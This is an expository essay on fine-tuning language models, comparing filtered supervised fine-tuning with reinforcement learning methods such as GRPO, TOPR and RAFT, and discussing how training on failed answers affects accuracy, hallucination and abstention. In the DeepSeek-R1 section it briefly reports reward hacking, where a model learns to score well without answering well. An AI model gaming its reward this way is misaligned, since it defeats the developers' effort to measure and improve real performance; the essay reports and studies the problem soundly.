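For any positive number x, x is at least 1 + log x. Putting the ratio in place of x gives

J ≥ average over old samples of R(y) log π(y) + a constant

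provided that no reward is negative. With pass/fail rewards, the average on the right is the log-probability of the accepted answers, multiplied by the fixed fraction that passed. Maximising it is supervised fine-tuning on the accepted answers. Fine-tuning on filtered data therefore raises a floor under the expected reward.

How much this guarantees depends on how close the lower bound is to the pass rate. At x = 1, where the model hasn't changed, both sides of the inequality are 1, but the right side is only 3.3 at x = 10 and −1.3 at x = 0.1. On known questions with q at 0.5, the pass rate and the bound both start at 0.78. When the answering share reaches 81%, the pass rate is 0.82 and the bound peaks at 0.80. A model that always answered would pass 90% of the time, but its bound is minus infinity because the training data still include abstentions, which such a model gives a probability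 of zero, so fine-tuning on those data will never choose this behavior even though it is the best.

Suppose a model chooses between two levers, where the left one succeeds half the time and the right one always succeeds. If the old data contain equal numbers of pulls on each, the right lever accounts for twice as many successes as the left. Qin and Springenberg, who give this example, report that fine-tuning on the successes produces a model that pulls the right lever about two-thirds of the time, although it should always do so. The p/q rule gives the same figure, since the odds of pulling the right lever double from 1 to 2.

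Their remedy is to restore the importance weights, so that accepted samples count for more as the current model becomes more likely to produce them. In the answering example, after the first round on known questions, the model answers 1.15 times as often as before and abstains 0.64 times as often. Weighting the original 63 answers and 15 abstentions by those factors gives odds of 7.56 to 1 in favor of answering, the same as a second round with fresh samples would give. With the levers, the weighted version learns to pull right every time.

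The weights are hard to control for long texts because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If each of 200 tokens has become 5% more probable, the answer's weight is about 17,000, and that one sample can dominate a batch. *VESPO* (2026) describes this as a multiplicative explosion of variance and regards the usual token-by-token corrections as a compromise. Qin and Springenberg clip the weights for each token and again for the whole answer.

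With weighting, their model solved 66.7% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics contest, and did better than a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a score of 17.6% on that contest for the same method with the same clipping range, and a higher score for its own method. The gap between 66.7% and 17.6% is probably due more to the starting models and data than to the weighting, so the evidence for a practical gain is weaker than the mathematical case.

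### Why bad answers can wreck training

The derivation of the lower bound requires rewards that are never negative. A negative reward reverses the inequality, so the lower bound on the expected reward becomes an upper bound, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the expected reward will rise.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain what goes wrong when training reuses a fixed set of samples with rewards of +1 and −1. The simplest reward-based update then maximises

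(sum over right answers of π_old(y) log π(y)) − (sum over wrong answers of π_old(y) log π(y))

The first part cannot rise above zero, because no answer can have a probability above 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The second can grow without limit, because each tenfold cut in a wrong answer's probability, whether from 1% to 0.1% or from 0.1% to 0.01%, improves the total by the same amount. Training can therefore keep improving the total by lowering the probability of an answer the model no longer gives, and the increasingly large changes to the parameters eventually spoil everything else the model writes.

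Fresh samples prevent this. A wrong answer with a probability of one in a million almost never appears in a new batch, so training stops lowering its probability. In a fixed dataset, the same answer appears on every pass, and its probability keeps being lowered.

Le Roux and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using 16 sampled solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems. The simple update did well at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its outputs were too degenerate to contain a recognisable final answer. PPO didn't collapse but made little progress, because its clipping soon stopped most samples from contributing to the update.

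Their own algorithm, TOPR, gives a right answer full weight, as in fine-tuning, and gives a wrong answer the weight π(y)/π_old(y), capped at 1. If a wrong answer's probability has fallen from 20% to 2%, it counts for a tenth as much, so training pushes against it less and less as its probability approaches zero. TOPR improved steadily on the same data. Training on the right answers alone was also stable, but it ended at a substantially lower accuracy.

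A baseline is harmless when a model learns from fresh samples, but it changes what the model learns from old ones. Le Roux and colleagues point out that subtracting a baseline of −1 turns rewards of +1 and −1 into 2 and 0. This is the same as filtering out the wrong answers, so right answers make up 100% of the total weight. Higher baselines give wrong answers more weight. If half the samples are right, a baseline of 0.8 gives right answers a weight of 0.2 and wrong ones 1.8, so right answers make up 10% of the total. Accuracy was best when their share was between 10% and 20%, and it fell markedly when their share was above 50%.

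These were mathematics problems with a program to check the answers, and learning from bad answers doesn't always help. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had people play a game in which they described abstract shapes and a model had to select the right ones. The model then reviewed its games and judged from the players' next remarks, such as "good" or "try again", whether they had been happy with each of its moves. The researchers compared filtered fine-tuning on the well-received moves with two methods that also used the bad ones. One was a form of REINFORCE with rewards of +1, 0 and −0.1, which reduced the weight of bad moves much as TOPR does. The other was KTO, which learns from examples marked as desirable or undesirable.

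Filtered fine-tuning did best over three rounds of live play. Chen and colleagues ran its stronger version for three more rounds, and its success rate rose from 31% at the start to 82%. KTO was the least stable, and one version began to produce invalid moves.

Label quality may explain some of this. People rarely disagreed when the model judged a move good, but it misjudged a fair number of moves overall, so many of the moves it labelled "bad" were probably fine. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that when there are many possible moves, a penalty suppresses one of them without indicating which would have been better. Rejecting one selection of shapes still leaves a player hundreds of others, whereas the model in the worked example could only answer or abstain.

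## Reasoning tasks trained with and without the failed attempts

Counting puzzles and school mathematics are useful for measuring how much failed attempts contribute to training, because a program can check every final answer. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) using the same problems and verifier, and GRPO scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher. Other researchers found a much smaller gap when they filtered fresh samples from the current model.

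### A counting task with the same problems for both methods

Each of Chaudhry's problems gives a range of whole numbers and a list of operations to carry out on them. In one, the solver takes the integers from 3 to 51, keeps the even ones, then keeps those divisible by 8, squares them, reverses the digits of each square and finds the median (the lower of the two middle values if the count is even). The numbers 8, 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48 pass the filters. Their squares, reversed, are 46, 652, 675, 4201, 61 and 4032, so the answer is 652. Each step is easy, but a mistake in any of them usually makes the final answer wrong.

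The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with about 4 billion parameters. Chaudhry trained it with LoRA, which leaves the network's own parameters alone and adjusts a small number of added ones. To grade the problems, Chaudhry sampled eight answers to each from the untrained model, much as one would to separate known questions from unknown ones. A problem was easy if at least six answers were right, hard if at most one was, and medium otherwise. There were three training sets:

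- the easy set, with 100 easy problems
- the mixed set, with 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems
- the curated set, with the 73 problems from the mixed set that the model got right at least once and wrong at least once in eight attempts

The curated set tests one explanation of GRPO's success. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, so in effect it skips problems that the model always or never solves. If this were its whole advantage over RFT, RFT should match GRPO after training on a set without those problems.

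For RFT, Chaudhry sampled once from the untrained model, taking 192 answers to each problem, and fine-tuned on the correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each with eight answers to each of eight problems, for a total of 19,200 answers. RFT had the same number of sampled answers on the easy and mixed sets, but 14,016 on the curated set. The reward was 1 for the right integer and 0 for anything else, including an answer that reached 4,352 tokens without finishing.

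Chaudhry tuned only RFT, trying nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes through the data for each training set and keeping the one that did best on 100 separate problems. GRPO used a single recipe, borrowed with small changes from the researchers who had designed the task. So if GRPO does better, the reason can't be that RFT's settings were chosen carelessly.

The table gives averages over three training runs with different random seeds, except for the untrained model and the last row, which are single runs. To produce a greedy answer, the model always picks the most probable next token. The last column covers 100 of the 300 test problems.

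| Training | Greedy answers right | Sampled answers right | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| RFT, easy set | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
| RFT, mixed set | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
| RFT, curated set | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| RFT in three rounds, curated set | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy set | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed set | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
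| GRPO, curated set | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, rewarded for format only | 63.7% | 60.3% | 94.0% |

On the curated set, GRPO scored 77.8% and RFT 66.9%, and GRPO led by at least 10 points for every seed. GRPO also led by 8.4 points on the easy set and 9.2 on the mixed set. Chaudhry added these two comparisons after seeing the test results, which normally weakens a finding, but both methods had the same number of samples in them, unlike on the curated set. The extra samples on the curated set are therefore unlikely to explain GRPO's lead there.

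RFT hardly changed the model's score on greedy answers. It raised the score on sampled answers by about 9 to 12 points, but the run in the last row raised it by 18 points by rewarding any finished answer that stated a result, right or wrong. Much of what the model learned from its own correct answers may therefore have been to finish and to write the result where the verifier checks for it.

### Gains on hard problems

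Most of GRPO's gain was on the hard test problems. The untrained model solved 29% of these, and the RFT models solved between 23% and 30%. The GRPO models solved 41% after training on the easy set, 53% after the curated set and 58% after the mixed set. On easy problems, every method scored between 92% and 97%.

One explanation is that RFT kept every correct answer, and most of those came from problems the model could already solve. About a third of the mixed set was hard, but hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers RFT kept. GRPO, by contrast, increasingly learned from problems the model solved only some of the time, because it learns nothing from a group of eight answers with identical rewards. Such groups rose from between 26% and 29% of the total at the start of training on mixed problems to between 61% and 70% by the end.

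Chaudhry predicted before any training that the curated set would give RFT most of this benefit, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated set than with the mixed one. This difference may mean little, since running the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points. Curating removed the problems that the model never solved but left the imbalance among the rest. Keeping the same number of correct answers per problem would address that imbalance more directly, and Chaudhry names it as a variant that might narrow the gap.

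Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 98 of 100 test problems at least once, and no trained model did better. GRPO made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but didn't extend the range of problems it could solve. Hard problems count as unknown under the usual sampling test, yet the model got more than half of them right after GRPO. Training can raise the chance of a correct answer on a counting problem, unlike in the worked example, because the question contains everything needed to answer it. This kind of practice wouldn't help a model that had never learned when Ole Rømer died.

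The experiment also gave the model no reason to abstain. If an answer had no clearly marked result, the scoring program took the last integer in the text, so a guess could only help the model's score.

### How much of the gap comes from fresh samples

GRPO also differs from RFT because it samples from the current model at every step. To estimate how much this contributes, Chaudhry ran RFT in three rounds on the curated set, sampling each new round's answers from the model the previous round produced. The score rose by 3.2 points, or about 30% of the 10.9-point gap. That share is uncertain because the three-round version also trained on more answers and for more steps.

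The other 7.7 points can't all be credited to learning from failures, because GRPO still refreshed its samples 300 times rather than three, used a learning rate five times as high and sampled more answers.

*Is It RL or Data?* is also a single-author preprint about one synthetic task and one model. A further test used problems with wider ranges and six to eight steps, compared with at most five in training. On these problems, GRPO's lead after training on the curated set was only 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to 8.5. The GRPO models wrote longer solutions and hit the token limit on 20% to 55% of the problems, which counted as failures. When Chaudhry doubled the limit, the lead grew to 11.5 points, but the GRPO models still hit the limit on 11% to 31% of the problems, so the result outside the training range remains unsettled. The lead on the ordinary test is more certain, because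 it stays at 6 points or more on every training set even if one counts every unfinished RFT answer as right and every unfinished GRPO answer as wrong.

### Filters that resample at every step

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which takes 1,024 mathematics problems at a time, samples four new answers to each from the current model, fine-tunes on the correct ones and repeats. Some versions filter more strictly. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), for example, describes RAFT as keeping only the highest-ranked answer to each prompt.

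An improved version, RAFT++, adds importance weights and PPO's clipping, because training updates the model several times on each batch. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised in mathematics, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller general model.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 60 from 19, 35 and 44 by writing 44 + 35 − 19.

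In the next table, the "Right and wrong" column covers methods that raise the probability of right answers and lower that of wrong ones with equal weight. These methods skip problems where the samples were all right or all wrong. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and those from Xiong and colleagues are averages over three mathematics tests.

| Source | Model and task | Before training | Right answers only | Right and wrong | GRPO |
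|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 23.6 | 56.1 | 56.4 | 56.3 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 13.1 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 28.4 |
| Samineni and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 22.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| Samineni and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 53.6 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
| Samineni and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 44.0 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
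| Samineni and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 0.0 | 56.9 | 54.9 | 56.0 |

In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, training on right answers alone came within a point of GRPO, but this depended on the weights and clipping. Plain RAFT, which has neither, scored 52.3% on the Qwen model, and a version with the weights but no clipping did worse.

Ordinary REINFORCE, which rewards right answers with +1 and wrong answers with −1 and leaves out no problems, scored 53.9% on the Qwen model and 24.2% on the Llama model. Both scores were below those of RAFT++, which ignores wrong answers. The largest improvement came from leaving out problems on which all four answers were wrong. On such a problem, REINFORCE makes all four answers less likely but has no correct answer to make more likely. GRPO skips these problems automatically.

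The questions a model gets wrong every time are mostly ones it doesn't know the answer to. If a developer wants the model to abstain on such questions, discarding them removes the examples where it should learn to say it doesn't know, and a mathematics score doesn't measure that loss.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Meanwhile, the RAFT++ model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities, fell much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues think the model stopped producing varied solutions and so had little new to learn from. They then raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Entropy fell less, and RAFT++ improved in the later stages. Wrong answers therefore seem to help GRPO partly by preserving variety, which can also be done in other ways.

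Samineni and colleagues go further, arguing that GRPO is itself a form of filtered fine-tuning repeated on fresh samples, because it gives a whole answer one reward and spreads it evenly over the tokens, regardless of which ones led to success. But the version that matched GRPO most consistently also trains on wrong answers, lowering their probability, so it isn't filtered fine-tuning in the ordinary sense. The version trained only on right answers was 3 points behind GRPO on GSM8K and 18 points behind on Countdown with the larger Qwen model, but 6 points ahead with the smaller one. These results hardly support a general rule about how much training on wrong answers helps.

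They also found a side effect of training on wrong answers. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its length, so each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less than each token in a short one. During training on Countdown, wrong answers grew much longer with the methods that trained on them, but not when the model learned only from right answers. Chaudhry's GRPO models also wrote longer solutions, even though their loss didn't divide by length, so the division can't be the only cause.

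These findings are compatible with Chaudhry's. A filter that resamples at every step has much of what makes GRPO effective, but Chaudhry did not test one. Xiong and colleagues also had a pool of about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry's RFT made several passes over one batch of answers to at most 100 problems. Chaudhry therefore claims only that samples drawn once from the untrained model were not enough in this setting.

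The models' starting points may also have mattered. In one of Samineni and colleagues' comparisons, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model already tuned for mathematics, got 0.07% of the GSM8K problems right before training and over 80% afterwards with every method. It could presumably do school arithmetic already, so most of its early failures were probably answers in a format that the verifier didn't accept. Training on right answers alone can teach the expected format. When most of the available improvement comes from learning the format, methods will look alike even if they differ in what else they can teach. Chaudhry's verifier accepted almost any format, so less of this easy improvement was available.

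### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves of the reward separately. They sampled eight answers to each problem from the current model, then trained one copy only on the right answers and another only on the wrong answers, to make them less likely. The model was again Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on 7,500 competition problems from MATH.

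The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points in its last column.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
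| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

On MATH, penalising wrong answers improved single-attempt accuracy slightly more than rewarding right ones. The difference was larger when the model had 256 attempts at each problem. Rewarding right answers alone left it unable to solve about 6% of the MATH problems it could previously have solved with that many attempts, while penalising wrong answers caused no such loss.

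Zhu and colleagues explain this with the effect of one training step on the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. When the model writes a token with probability π and the answer turns out to be wrong, the scores change in proportion to

the token it wrote: −π(1 − π)

any other token v: +π · π(v)

where π(v) is the probability of the other token. The signs are reversed when the answer is right. A reward therefore pushes down every alternative, including tokens that would have led to another correct solution. A penalty pushes the alternatives up, and the likeliest ones rise most.

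The first formula also keeps the penalty from damaging what the model does well. Most tokens in a wrong solution are ordinary words that the model was nearly certain of. At a probability of 99%, π(1 − π) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at 50%, so the penalty hardly changes the probabilities of these words. The value is equally small at 1%, so training has little further effect on a token that has already become rare. TOPR's shrinking weights do the same for old samples.

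The second formula shows how a penalty affects abstention. In an invented example that treats each answer as a single token, a model asked for a date gives one wrong year with a probability of 60%, another wrong year with 30% and "I don't know" with 10%. A step that penalises the first year, with the changes above applied at full size, lowers it to 50% and raises the second year to 38% and "I don't know" to only 11%. The model mostly moves to the next most plausible wrong year, and abstaining gains much only after training has penalised the other wrong years too.

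In mathematics, the next most plausible candidate is often right, at least for a strong model. Zhu and colleagues say that their method suits models with good prior knowledge, such as the Qwen series. They also trained Qwen3-4B with its usual "thinking" mode turned off. Penalizing wrong answers alone was enough to bring out ability the model already had, raising its MATH score to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO and close to the 94.5% it scores in thinking mode. Training on right answers brought no improvement and lowered some scores.

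Penalties can also fail completely. When Samineni and colleagues trained on wrong answers only, both of their Qwen models learned GSM8K about as well as with GRPO, but neither solved any Countdown problems. Both had started with almost no success on Countdown, and if a model gives correct solutions almost no probability, making wrong ones less likely does little to raise it. But starting accuracy doesn't predict the outcome by itself. The smaller model also began near zero on GSM8K and reached 55%, perhaps because there it only had to learn to state its answers properly.

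The best overall results in the table come from training on both right and wrong answers, with each right answer given a tenth of the weight of a wrong one. If half the samples are right, they make up about 9% of the total weight. Le Roux and colleagues, using old samples and a different algorithm, got their best results when that share was 10% to 20%. The agreement may be a coincidence, but in both cases the usual filter, which gives right answers all of the weight, did clearly worse.

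Chaudhry's results only partly fit this picture. RFT lowered the number of problems solved within 64 attempts by two to four out of 100, as expected from training only on right answers. GRPO, which trains on both right and wrong answers, lowered it by one to two, but 100 problems are too few to reliably distinguish between such small losses.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A wrong solution usually contains many correct steps. In one GSM8K problem, Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents, so she still needs $5. A solution that counts the grandparents' gift as $15 but gets everything else right gives an answer of $20. Penalising the whole text makes its correct first step less likely as well as the mistake. Xiong and colleagues suspect that, for this reason, labels based only on the final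 answer are too coarse and limit what a model can learn from its failures.

An earlier experiment measured how much a finer label could add. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), Setlur, Garg and colleagues had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new math problems with solutions. They then used several methods to train two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K-style and MATH-style problems.

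The simplest method was supervised fine-tuning on the large models' solutions. Setlur and colleagues next sampled 100 solutions to each problem from the fine-tuned model and trained on up to four correct ones. This form of RFT did as well as ordinary fine-tuning on twice as many problems. Adding more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the model worse. The verifier checked only the final answer, so solutions with a pointless or mistaken step could pass if the model recovered later. To confirm the cause, the researchers inserted such steps into correct solutions. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the model that had written the originals.

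To learn from wrong solutions, they looked for the step where each one went wrong. They cut a solution after each step, had the model finish it several times from there, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They took the first step with the lowest success rate as the mistake. In Betty's case, a model that continues from a correct total of her own money will often succeed, but one that continues from $15 for the grandparents will nearly always fail.

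The training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. The preferred text was a correct solution, and the rejected text was a wrong solution up to and including the mistake. The resulting models did as well as models given ordinary fine-tuning on eight times as many problems. When the pairs were complete right and wrong solutions, chosen without looking for the mistake, DPO brought no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

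In ordinary fine-tuning, the error rate fell in proportion to the number of problems raised to the power −0.15 on GSM8K and −0.05 on MATH, so eight times as much data would remove only about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The method that used failed attempts learned from a fixed set of samples, as filtering does, rather than from new ones. Setlur and colleagues prove that an idealised version of it has the same solution as a kind of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage.

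*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. The paper also describes training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, for use as negative examples. A short factual answer such as "1712" leaves less room for these refinements because only one step could be wrong.

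### DeepSeek-R1 and its small copies

The best-known case for demonstrations comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. The first, R1-Zero, learned through GRPO alone, with rewards for correct answers and for the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 sampled answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in all, roughly 277 times as many as GRPO had in Chaudhry's experiment.

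R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. It was also limited at writing and general questions, which its rewards didn't cover. For R1, DeepSeek therefore alternated the two kinds of training:

1. It collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning to start from.
2. It applied GRPO to reasoning problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
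3. It sampled answers from the resulting model, selected good ones and used them for supervised fine-tuning, together with data on other tasks.
4. It applied GRPO again, now also with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The third stage is filtered fine-tuning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it used about 800,000 samples to consolidate the model's reasoning and restore its general abilities. Rewards could also change the model's style, but the reward for staying in one language slightly lowered performance. In the final stage, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without answering well. A filter is less exposed to this problem because it uses the score only once, to choose among existing answers.

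DeepSeek also passed R1's reasoning on to several smaller models, a practice known as distillation, using supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that these models performed better than a small model that DeepSeek trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. The distilled models based on Qwen 32B and Llama 70B also beat OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and coding tasks.

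So a small model can learn more from a strong model's good answers than from its own failures. Chaudhry's figures for 64 attempts suggest that this is because reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at what it can already do occasionally, whereas a demonstration can contain reasoning that the small model would almost never have found.

But R1 had learned from millions of wrong answers before it wrote the demonstrations, and the small models copied the result, much as FeedME may have copied habits from OpenAI's earlier models. The comparison shows that once one model has learned from failures, others can share the benefit by imitating it, but not that filtering alone could have produced R1's answers.

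Solutions from a stronger model aren't always better training data, either. Setlur and colleagues compared training sets with exactly one correct solution per problem, and the small model did more than a percentage point better when trained on its own solutions than on those of GPT-4 and Gemini. They found that its own solutions were more probable under the pretrained model, and so easier to learn without memorising. However, the small model had written them only after being fine-tuned on the large models' solutions, so the advantage still depended on the large models.

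## The argument that demonstrations teach a model to guess

A question about a fact, unlike a mathematics problem, usually doesn't contain the information needed to answer it. If a demonstration states a fact that the model never learned, the model may learn to give answers that merely sound right. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the first author of the PPO paper, argued in an April 2023 lecture at Berkeley that supervised learning is therefore not enough to prevent hallucination (Schulman, 2023, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The news site The Decoder published a detailed account of the lecture.

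### The Han Solo example

Schulman pictured a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on this graph and outputs tokens. Suppose the training data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph already contains that fact, this example teaches the model to output facts from the graph without adding new ones.

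In another example, the question is the name of the Star Wars spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer is "Solo". A model that has the film in its graph again learns to state what the graph contains. If the film is missing, training still pushes the model to produce a title, so it learns to give a plausible title when asked for one.

The labeler who writes "Solo" can't tell which of these is happening. The answer is correct either way, so checking the dataset for errors wouldn't reveal the problem. The same dataset can also be good for one model and bad for another.

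According to The Decoder, Schulman said that training on incorrect answers can also cause a model to withhold information. For example, if a labeler who has never heard of the film writes "I don't know", a model that has the title stored would learn not to give it.

Schulman expected the same problem when a model writes the demonstrations. He mentioned Alpaca, a small model fine-tuned on the outputs of a larger one. The small model learns to follow instructions, but it also learns to answer questions that only the larger model can answer correctly, and he predicted that it would hallucinate more.

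### Acting on information the model never had

An alignment researcher had made a more general version of this argument while GPT-3 was still current. It starts from the fact that a person giving a demonstration often knows things that aren't in the prompt. Write h for this hidden knowledge. A model that imitates the person as well as possible gives each answer the probability

π(answer) = Σ P(h) P(answer | h)

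where P(h) is how likely the model finds each possible h, and the last term is how likely a person who knew h would be to give that answer. Sampling from this formula amounts to guessing h at random and then behaving as if one had observed it.

Suppose people at a station answer the question "Which platform does the train leave from?" after looking at the departures board, which isn't in the prompt. The train leaves from platform 4 on 50% of days, platform 2 on 30% and platform 7 on 20%. A model that imitates these answers as well as possible names the three platforms in the same proportions, and always sounds as sure as someone who has read the board.

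The model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated in this example, but a traveller sees only one confident answer. Supervised fine-tuning also discourages the honest reply, "I don't know". If the model moved half of its probability to that reply, every demonstrated answer would become half as likely, and the average loss would rise by log 2, or about 0.69.

The same thing happens with actions. If a person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, a model that imitates the person will use one just as rarely, even if the model is bad at arithmetic. A model that knows more than the person will gather information it doesn't need, then ignore what it knows and make the person's mistakes, which can make it look less capable than it is.

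Giving the model everything the demonstrator knew would solve the problem in theory, but in practice people rely on too much unstated knowledge, and the model's output doesn't show when something is missing. A more capable model would still have the problem, because the training objective still wouldn't reward it for matching its confidence to what it knows.

A reward can correct a model's calibration, since a model that is too confident or too cautious receives less reward. But a model trained on a reward can also learn to exploit its flaws. The researcher therefore suggested a penalty for drift that is small for corrections to calibration and large for other changes. The usual penalty doesn't distinguish between them. With InstructGPT's settings, raising the probability of "I don't know" from 1% to 50% lowers the reward for that answer by about 0.08 points, and the same rise for an invented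 date lowers its reward by exactly the same amount.

### Goldberg's restatement and the value of being told "no"

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg had wondered why anyone would use reinforcement learning when supervised fine-tuning was easier and worked well. He found what he considered the main reason in Schulman's lecture. His *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) restates the argument and limits it to one kind of request.

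The argument concerns questions that the model must answer truthfully from its own knowledge, not prompts that supply a text to work from or ask for something creative. When a demonstration gives an answer the model doesn't know, Goldberg sees two possible results. The model may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but not very useful, or it may generalise from the example, as developers normally want, and learn to make things up.

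Goldberg concludes that developers "must" use reinforcement learning for such questions. A model may get some guesses right at first, but most are wrong, so guessing earns bad scores in the long run. This again requires a reward that scores abstaining higher than a wrong answer.

Goldberg also makes a separate argument for negative feedback that doesn't depend on what the model knows. A learner that only sees demonstrations depends on the teacher's choice of examples. If every example is a question with a correct answer, the examples fit the rule "always answer" as well as they fit "answer what you know", and a careless teacher may never include an example that distinguishes the two. A learner that can try an answer and be told it is wrong can discover for itself which rule is right. This works even if the teacher is careless or hostile, as long as the feedback is accurate.

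This is a claim about the worst case. Goldberg believes it is part of the reason for using reinforcement learning, but considers Schulman's argument potentially more important. A third argument is that imitation unfairly penalises good answers worded differently from the demonstration. Goldberg gives this little weight because supervised fine-tuning works well in practice anyway.

In the essay, Goldberg counts any method that uses an external scoring function as reinforcement learning. Human ratings of a model's own samples are such a function, so part of FeedME could count as the reinforcement learning he recommends. His case against demonstrations therefore doesn't settle whether filtering is enough.

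### Learning how to hedge and when to hedge

Schulman proposed using both demonstrations and reinforcement learning. He wanted the fine-tuning data to include examples in which the assistant expresses uncertainty, challenges a false premise or admits a mistake, so that the model learns how to do these things. Reinforcement learning would then teach it when to do them.

This plan assumes that the model has some internal sign of whether it knows an answer. The Decoder reports Schulman's view that models seem able to estimate this, at least for simple questions.

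Goldberg suggests teaching the model to say "I don't know" with some supervised examples before switching to rewards, because rewards can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives.

When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, then listed theories from "some experts". It hedged without questioning the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model made this mistake because its training prompts contained too few false premises for it to learn how to deal with them.

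Supervised examples of abstention are hard to write because the labeler still can't see what the model has learned. Goldberg notes that a developer could train the model never to answer questions about people, but the topic of a question is a poor guide to whether the model has learned the answer. He also warns that either kind of training may teach a model to answer "I don't know" too often, and calls this an open research problem.

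Schulman doubted that the ranking-based rewards OpenAI was using could teach the boundary precisely. His proposal described what rewards could do if they measured the right thing.

### Lucky guesses in filtered samples

Schulman and Goldberg were discussing demonstrations in general, not FeedME, but their argument applies in full to the human-written answers in FeedME's training set. Model samples are less likely to teach guessing if they come from the model being trained, because a correct answer usually reflects information the model already has. Filtering the samples therefore checks for that information, which a labeler can't do by writing an answer.

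But lucky guesses also pass the filter, as "1710" did in the Rømer example. If a model guesses correctly one time in ten and answers the Han Solo question ten times, then on average nine titles are wrong and one is "Solo". Filtered fine-tuning trains only on the correct title. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the ten samples total −8, less than the 0 that abstaining would earn.

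How much this matters depends on how many lucky guesses reach the training set. For example, a model might get each of 1,000 known questions right 90% of the time and each of 1,000 unknown ones right 10% of the time. If it always answers, and the developer keeps one correct answer to each question when there is one, the expected training sets are as follows.

| Source of answers | Known questions included | Unknown questions included | Share unknown |
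|---|---|---|---|
| A person answers every question | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 sample per question | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 4 samples per question | 1,000 | 344 | 26% |
| 9 samples per question | 1,000 | 613 | 38% |
| 30 samples per question | 1,000 | 958 | 49% |

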